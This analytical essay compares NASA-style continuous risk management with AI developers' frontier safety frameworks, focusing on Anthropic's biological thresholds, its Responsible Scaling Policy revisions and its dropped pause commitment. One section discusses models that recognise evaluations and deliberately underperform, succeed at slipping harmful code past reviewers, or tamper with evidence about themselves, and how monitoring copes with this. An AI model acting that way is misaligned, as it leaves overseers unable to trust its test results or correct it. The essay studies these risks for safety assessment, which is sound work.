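Lists of the stages of AI risk management often have no separate place for tracking or communication. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists five stages: identification, assessment, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and communication out of their review to keep its scope manageable. The omission is understandable in a literature review, but monitoring and communication keep a risk list from going out of date.

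The measure function in NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for ways to track identified risks over time, and organizations have to document the risks they can't measure. They also decide how often to review the process, so a company that reviews it once a year could claim to follow the framework. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies NIST's categories to general-purpose models and marks some steps as high priority.

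Campos and colleagues want developers to repeat their tests at fixed time intervals and whenever the computing power used in training has grown by a set amount. The fixed intervals matter because new tools and prompting techniques can make a finished model more capable. A key risk indicator's threshold serves the same purpose as the guidebook's trigger. The control indicator adds a comparable number for whether the response is working, which the guidebook's display example lacked.

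The EU Code combines testing at chosen points during development with monitoring after release. Developers also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. These updates are less frequent than the guidebook's weekly and monthly meetings, but they serve a different purpose because they go to a regulator. A company can still meet as often as it likes between updates.

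Campos and colleagues give advice on internal communication similar to the guidebook's, without citing it. They warn that managers at each level have an incentive to report good news, so senior leaders may receive only a small fraction of the information they need. Their remedies include anonymous reporting and a culture in which staff can raise concerns without retaliation. All three frameworks call for more communication with outsiders than the guidebook, whose example project told its customer only about selected risks. NIST wants organizations to collect feedback from people their systems may affect, Campos and colleagues want companies to disclose risks to society, and the Code requires developers to report serious incidents.

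### Anthropic's biological thresholds

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a lower threshold for a model's help with known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and safety, treats it as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

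The identification step is explicit. In the guidebook's form, the risk for Opus 5.5 might be that the model can help people make a known weapon (condition), so someone who would otherwise have failed may succeed and kill many people (consequence). But a fixed threshold covers only a danger that somebody has already thought of, whereas any engineer in the ABC story could add a new risk to the list.

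Capability tests complete only part of the analysis. They estimate how much a model could help an attacker, but not how many people will try. NASA similarly separates these questions when it assumes that an attacker is present and estimates the chance of a breach. But a capability score doesn't give even that conditional probability, because an attacker with good advice can still fail. Bengio and colleagues note that frontier safety frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation and nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative limits on risk. Without quantitative risk estimates, it would be difficult to add biological risk to a model's other risks.

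Planning is the strongest part. Bengio and colleagues describe the basic pattern as an if-then commitment: if a model can meaningfully help novices create such weapons, the developer adds stronger security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. The developer doesn't have to wait for proof. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that their new models might help someone create biological weapons. In CRM terms, the disposition for known weapons is "mitigate", while for novel weapons Mythos 5.2's disposition is closer to "watch".

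AI developers track risks by testing each new model and monitoring its use. They publish some of the results in system cards, but these appear with the finished model, too late for a mid-development check like the one in the guidebook's display example.

The control step is explicit when a model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are ready. It is less explicit when they aren't, especially since February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported this change in its November coverage of a statement criticizing the company. Following the guidebook would mean agreeing in advance on a contingency plan and its trigger.

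Communication with the public is unusually open by the guidebook's standards, but formal acceptance of the remaining risk is weaker than at NASA. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from 2025, named the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer as the final decision makers, but it didn't require anyone outside the company to agree on behalf of the people a weapon might kill.

### How other developers reassess their models

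OpenAI and Google DeepMind also set capability thresholds, but their 2025 frameworks differed in when the thresholds took effect. OpenAI required safeguards for a "High" capability, and for a "Critical" one it also required a halt to development until the safeguards met a higher standard. It therefore had to assess the most dangerous capabilities while still building a model. Google DeepMind used early warning evaluations with alert thresholds meant to show that a model was approaching a critical level. OpenAI's framework called for reassessing a released model if the model or the way people could use it changed significantly. Google DeepMind planned to update a released model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is acceptably safe, as it learned more about threats.

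Some smaller or less prominent frameworks come closer to particular parts of CRM. The AI company Magic used capability benchmark scores to decide when to run fuller tests of dangerous capabilities, which reserved the expensive tests for models that might need them. NVIDIA had five levels of model risk. Engineering teams documented the lower levels themselves, a business unit leader had to approve a detailed assessment at level four, and an independent committee had to approve one at level five. This is much like NASA's elevation, because a risk score determines who has to approve.

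## Does the cycle work, and do its assumptions hold for AI?

The evidence that CRM improves projects is mostly examples, most of them from the people who developed it. Dorofee and colleagues give one real case, from a major Defense Department program. New missions required extra equipment that might have pushed an aircraft past its weight limit. Because staff raised this early, the program manager could justify paying for design work to start sooner, which avoided a year's delay.

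That figure assumes the aircraft would certainly have been too heavy otherwise. If the chance of that was 50 percent, the expected saving was six months, and nobody can now find out what the chance was. Dorofee and colleagues more or less admit this when they ask how anyone could quantify the savings from a risk that never became a problem, and conclude that there are no clear-cut answers.

In *Putting risk management into practice*, Williams, Walker and Dorofee (1997) drew on six years of experience with defense programs that relied heavily on software. They discuss ineffective methods as well as effective ones, but all three had helped write the guidebook. Each program also chose the processes that best fitted its work culture, so a program that did well may have done so because its culture was already good.

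The SEI's later assessments were more pessimistic. Its *Mission Risk Diagnostic (MRD) Method Description* (2012) repeats a finding from a 2010 SEI report that most programs used risk management, yet preventable failures continued "at an alarming rate". The SEI traced many of these failures to weak risk management. This weakens the case for CRM but doesn't refute it, since many of the programs may have used something much less rigorous, and the SEI was again offering its own remedy.

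### Columbia and Starliner

Official investigators have looked much harder at how NASA accepts risk. Insulating foam fell from the space shuttle's fuel tank on more than 80 percent of the 79 missions with usable pictures, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. In January 2003 a piece broke open the wing of the shuttle Columbia, and all seven astronauts died during the return to Earth. NASA had identified the danger long before, and the foam had at first raised serious safety concerns. But over time NASA came to call it an "accepted risk", although no mission had ever met the debris requirements.

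Almost every step of the cycle after identification failed. NASA did too little trend analysis, and it had missed two of the seven times foam came off the same part of the tank. When foam came off there again in 2002, NASA set the deadline for finding the cause after the next planned launch, then extended it past Columbia's launch. During Columbia's flight, managers wanted engineers to prove that the foam strike was dangerous, when they should have asked for proof that the shuttle was safe. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) adds that safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without any supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do it.

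Boeing's Starliner capsule is a fairer test of NPR 8000.4 than the Columbia accident, because the directive was only nine months old when Columbia took off. When Starliner first carried astronauts, in June 2024, revision C and its rules on accepting risk had been in force for two years.

Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights, and tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits. NASA accepted the risk anyway. The investigators, whom The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes, concluded that NASA did so without resolving the heat problem and therefore mischaracterized its severity. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the space station, and it couldn't dock until four of them were working again.

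Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, blamed leadership more than hardware in a letter covered by NASASpaceflight (2026). He described more than thirty scheduled launch attempts and a widespread belief that the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. Some staff also felt they had to prove that the capsule was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof as on Columbia. NASA then took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. SpaceQ reported that a safety panel found staff were unsure who owned the risk because NASA had not declared a mishap during the flight.

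NASA got one important decision right when it brought the capsule home empty. On the way down a different thruster failed, leaving a single backup that the astronauts' lives would have depended on if they had been aboard.

Neither case can show how often the cycle prevents accidents, because investigators study flights that go wrong, and a prevented disaster may leave nothing to investigate. SpaceX has completed 12 crewed missions under the same NASA program, though its engineering may explain that record better than NASA's procedures do. But the investigations do show that an agency with detailed rules for accepting a risk can still accept one it doesn't understand.

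### Who bears the loss

The ABC team had reason to worry about late testing because a delay would have hurt its own project. An AI developer, however, may not have to pay for most of the harm it causes. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other people, and that the developer would have to cover only $50 million of it. The total risk exposure is $10 million, but the developer's share is $500,000, so a developer that counted only its own losses would underestimate the risk by a factor of 20.

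An AI developer may not know who is exposed to the risks of its models. Ziosi and colleagues point out that other companies adapt frontier models for uses in many sectors, which makes it harder to distinguish a system's producer from its users and to trace the system's effects on outsiders.

AI developers could make safety a requirement, as NASA does. The cycle could then treat harm to a stranger as a shortfall like any other. Other industries have shown that such a requirement can be precise. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

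This reply mostly succeeds, but somebody has to choose the number, and a developer that chooses its own still has the same incentive to be lenient. Some researchers therefore want public input, for example through panels of people with different interests. Developers' capability thresholds also miss some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights, which don't show up in tests of a model's performance.

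### Setting requirements in advance

NASA can set a 50 kg limit for a science module before anyone builds it, because it knows the module will have a weight. But training a frontier model can produce abilities that nobody specified. Ziosi and colleagues ask when a developer could know enough to set its objectives, since later findings about the model may change what they should be. They class this as a challenge to traditional risk management itself, not merely a failure to apply it.

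Anthropic ran into the problem with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework. In 2023 it left the safeguards for its higher capability levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that even the thresholds it had defined turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

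In the guidebook's display example, staff checked their trigger while more than half the code was still unwritten. A biology trial that takes longer than developing the next model can't give a developer such an early warning.

Developers can still do a lot beforehand. Campos and colleagues want most of the planning finished before the final training run, and a plan can include what to do if a test is inconclusive. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Such a rule doesn't require a forecast of what the model will be able to do. It also puts the burden of proof on the people who think the system is safe, as Columbia's managers should have done.

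Version 3.0 relies more heavily on this idea. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety but doesn't specify in advance which tests or safeguards they must use. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. So a developer can decide before training how much harm it will tolerate, but it can't yet be sure that it can measure whether a model stays below that level.

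### Tests that a model may recognize

NASA's tracking data were often poor, and on 30 percent of all shuttle missions the pictures weren't good enough to tell whether foam had come off. But filming the foam didn't affect how it fell. By contrast, an AI model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test. Developers have reported that some models show signs of recognizing evaluations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company can't guarantee that it will always meet its own standard on sabotage, partly because models may increasingly detect and manipulate tests.

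Conditional likelihood, NASA's way of handling attackers whose intentions are unknown, avoids part of this problem. The developer assumes that the model is trying to evade safeguards and estimates only the chance that it would succeed. If testers tell a model to slip harmful code past a team of reviewers, and it succeeds in 3 of 100 attempts, the 3 percent estimate is useful whether or not the model would ever try this on its own. The developer therefore doesn't have to rely on tests of the model's intentions.

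The estimate assumes that the model tried as hard as it could. If it recognized the exercise and held back, the true figure might be 30 percent. Developers who use conditional likelihood therefore do not need to know a model's motives, but they still need an accurate measure of its abilities. Human experts could play the attacker to provide a second estimate, although this helps less if the model is better at the task than they are.

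Even an accurate estimate of 3 percent isn't very reassuring if the model can make many attempts. Over 100 independent attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. But the reviewers would probably catch one of the early attempts, so safety depends on whether the developer then stops the model or lets it continue.

Anthropic also warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, in which case a model could tamper with the evidence about itself. It plans to keep central records of all critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behavior by staff and models. This should help with ordinary misconduct, but it will help less with a deceptive model if the AI doing the searching is deceptive too.

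### Who can object

The Columbia board found that safety staff were poorly placed to object because the shuttle program funded their work. One official held four roles across the program, Johnson Space Center and headquarters, and had to independently assess his own activities. The board wanted an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and waivers. NASA's Technical Authorities now help do much the same.

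Its best evidence came from the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center that checks launches for the US Air Force and is under no cost or schedule pressure. The Air Force's expendable rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as which rockets they flew and how much they spent. Still, a fivefold gap is hard to dismiss, and it supports independent review better than anything the SEI offered supports CRM as a whole.

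Formal independence may not be enough. One person interviewed about Starliner said opposing the majority felt like "pushing a rock uphill". NASA's notice about its safety panel's 2025 report lists technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges.

Several groups could object to an AI developer's decisions, but most are weaker checks than a Technical Authority. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in certain circumstances. These experts must have no major conflicts of interest and must see the reports with few or no redactions. But Anthropic appoints them, they review its reasoning without deciding whether it may release a model, and none of its models required such a review when the policy took effect. A company's board can overrule its managers but depends on them for much of its information. Anthropic notes that California,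 New York and the EU have started to require developers to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, but this is a much weaker requirement than having to get a government's permission.

NASA also judges its own risks, and outside experts who publish their criticism of an AI developer have an advantage over NASA's internal checks, because they may be harder to ignore than a colleague. But at NASA a Technical Authority's objection sends the decision to a higher level, whereas an AI company can release a model despite a critical review. In 2002 a task force proposed going further and giving an independent safety office one of three "keys" needed to launch a shuttle. Outside reviewers of AI have no comparable power to block a release. Anthropic's own policy suggests that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate,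 which would give them that power.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitment

NASA treats loosening a safety requirement as a decision to accept risk. The first version of Anthropic's policy strictly required the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide standard alone, though it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that its competitors are meeting the standard too.

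Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on every developer. If one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cites slow progress by governments and its own ambiguous test results, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Some of the safeguards may be impossible for any one company to achieve. The research organization RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Semafor reported that a board member preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

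Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them conclude that safety commitments from AI companies are worth nothing. Mowshowitz also asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

The dispute is largely about whether a pause by one company would reduce the total risk. Anthropic may be right that it wouldn't, but it concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer stops and careless ones continue, has not yet arisen. Competition was also foreseeable in 2023, when the company promised to pause regardless of what others did. A commitment to stop is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, so the critics have good reason to trust Anthropic's next commitment less.

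Anthropic did some of what NASA would have required. It explained the change publicly and kept the earlier versions available. It also decided against defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, which would have been like raising the science module's limit to 55 kg. But it didn't estimate in its announcement how much risk the change adds, and it didn't need approval from any authority above the company. Under NASA's rule, the change counts as accepting risk, even if it was the right decision.

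Starliner shows the danger of accepting risk for strategic reasons. NASA wanted two companies that could carry astronauts, so that it would not depend on one. The aim was sensible, but NASA now acknowledges that it let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. Anthropic's strategic reason for accepting risk is to stay at the frontier. Doing so might well make the world safer, but the same reason could justify almost any individual risk, so someone needs to judge the technical case separately.

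Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.0 does include a modest guard against loosening the published safety goals that replaced some of the firmer commitments. The company says it will strive not to make these goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them.

Developers can also loosen a standard without changing its wording. Ziosi and colleagues describe a growing reliance on marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each new model may be 10 percent riskier than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline without anyone breaking a rule or formally accepting the increase. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they don't allow any increase in risk.
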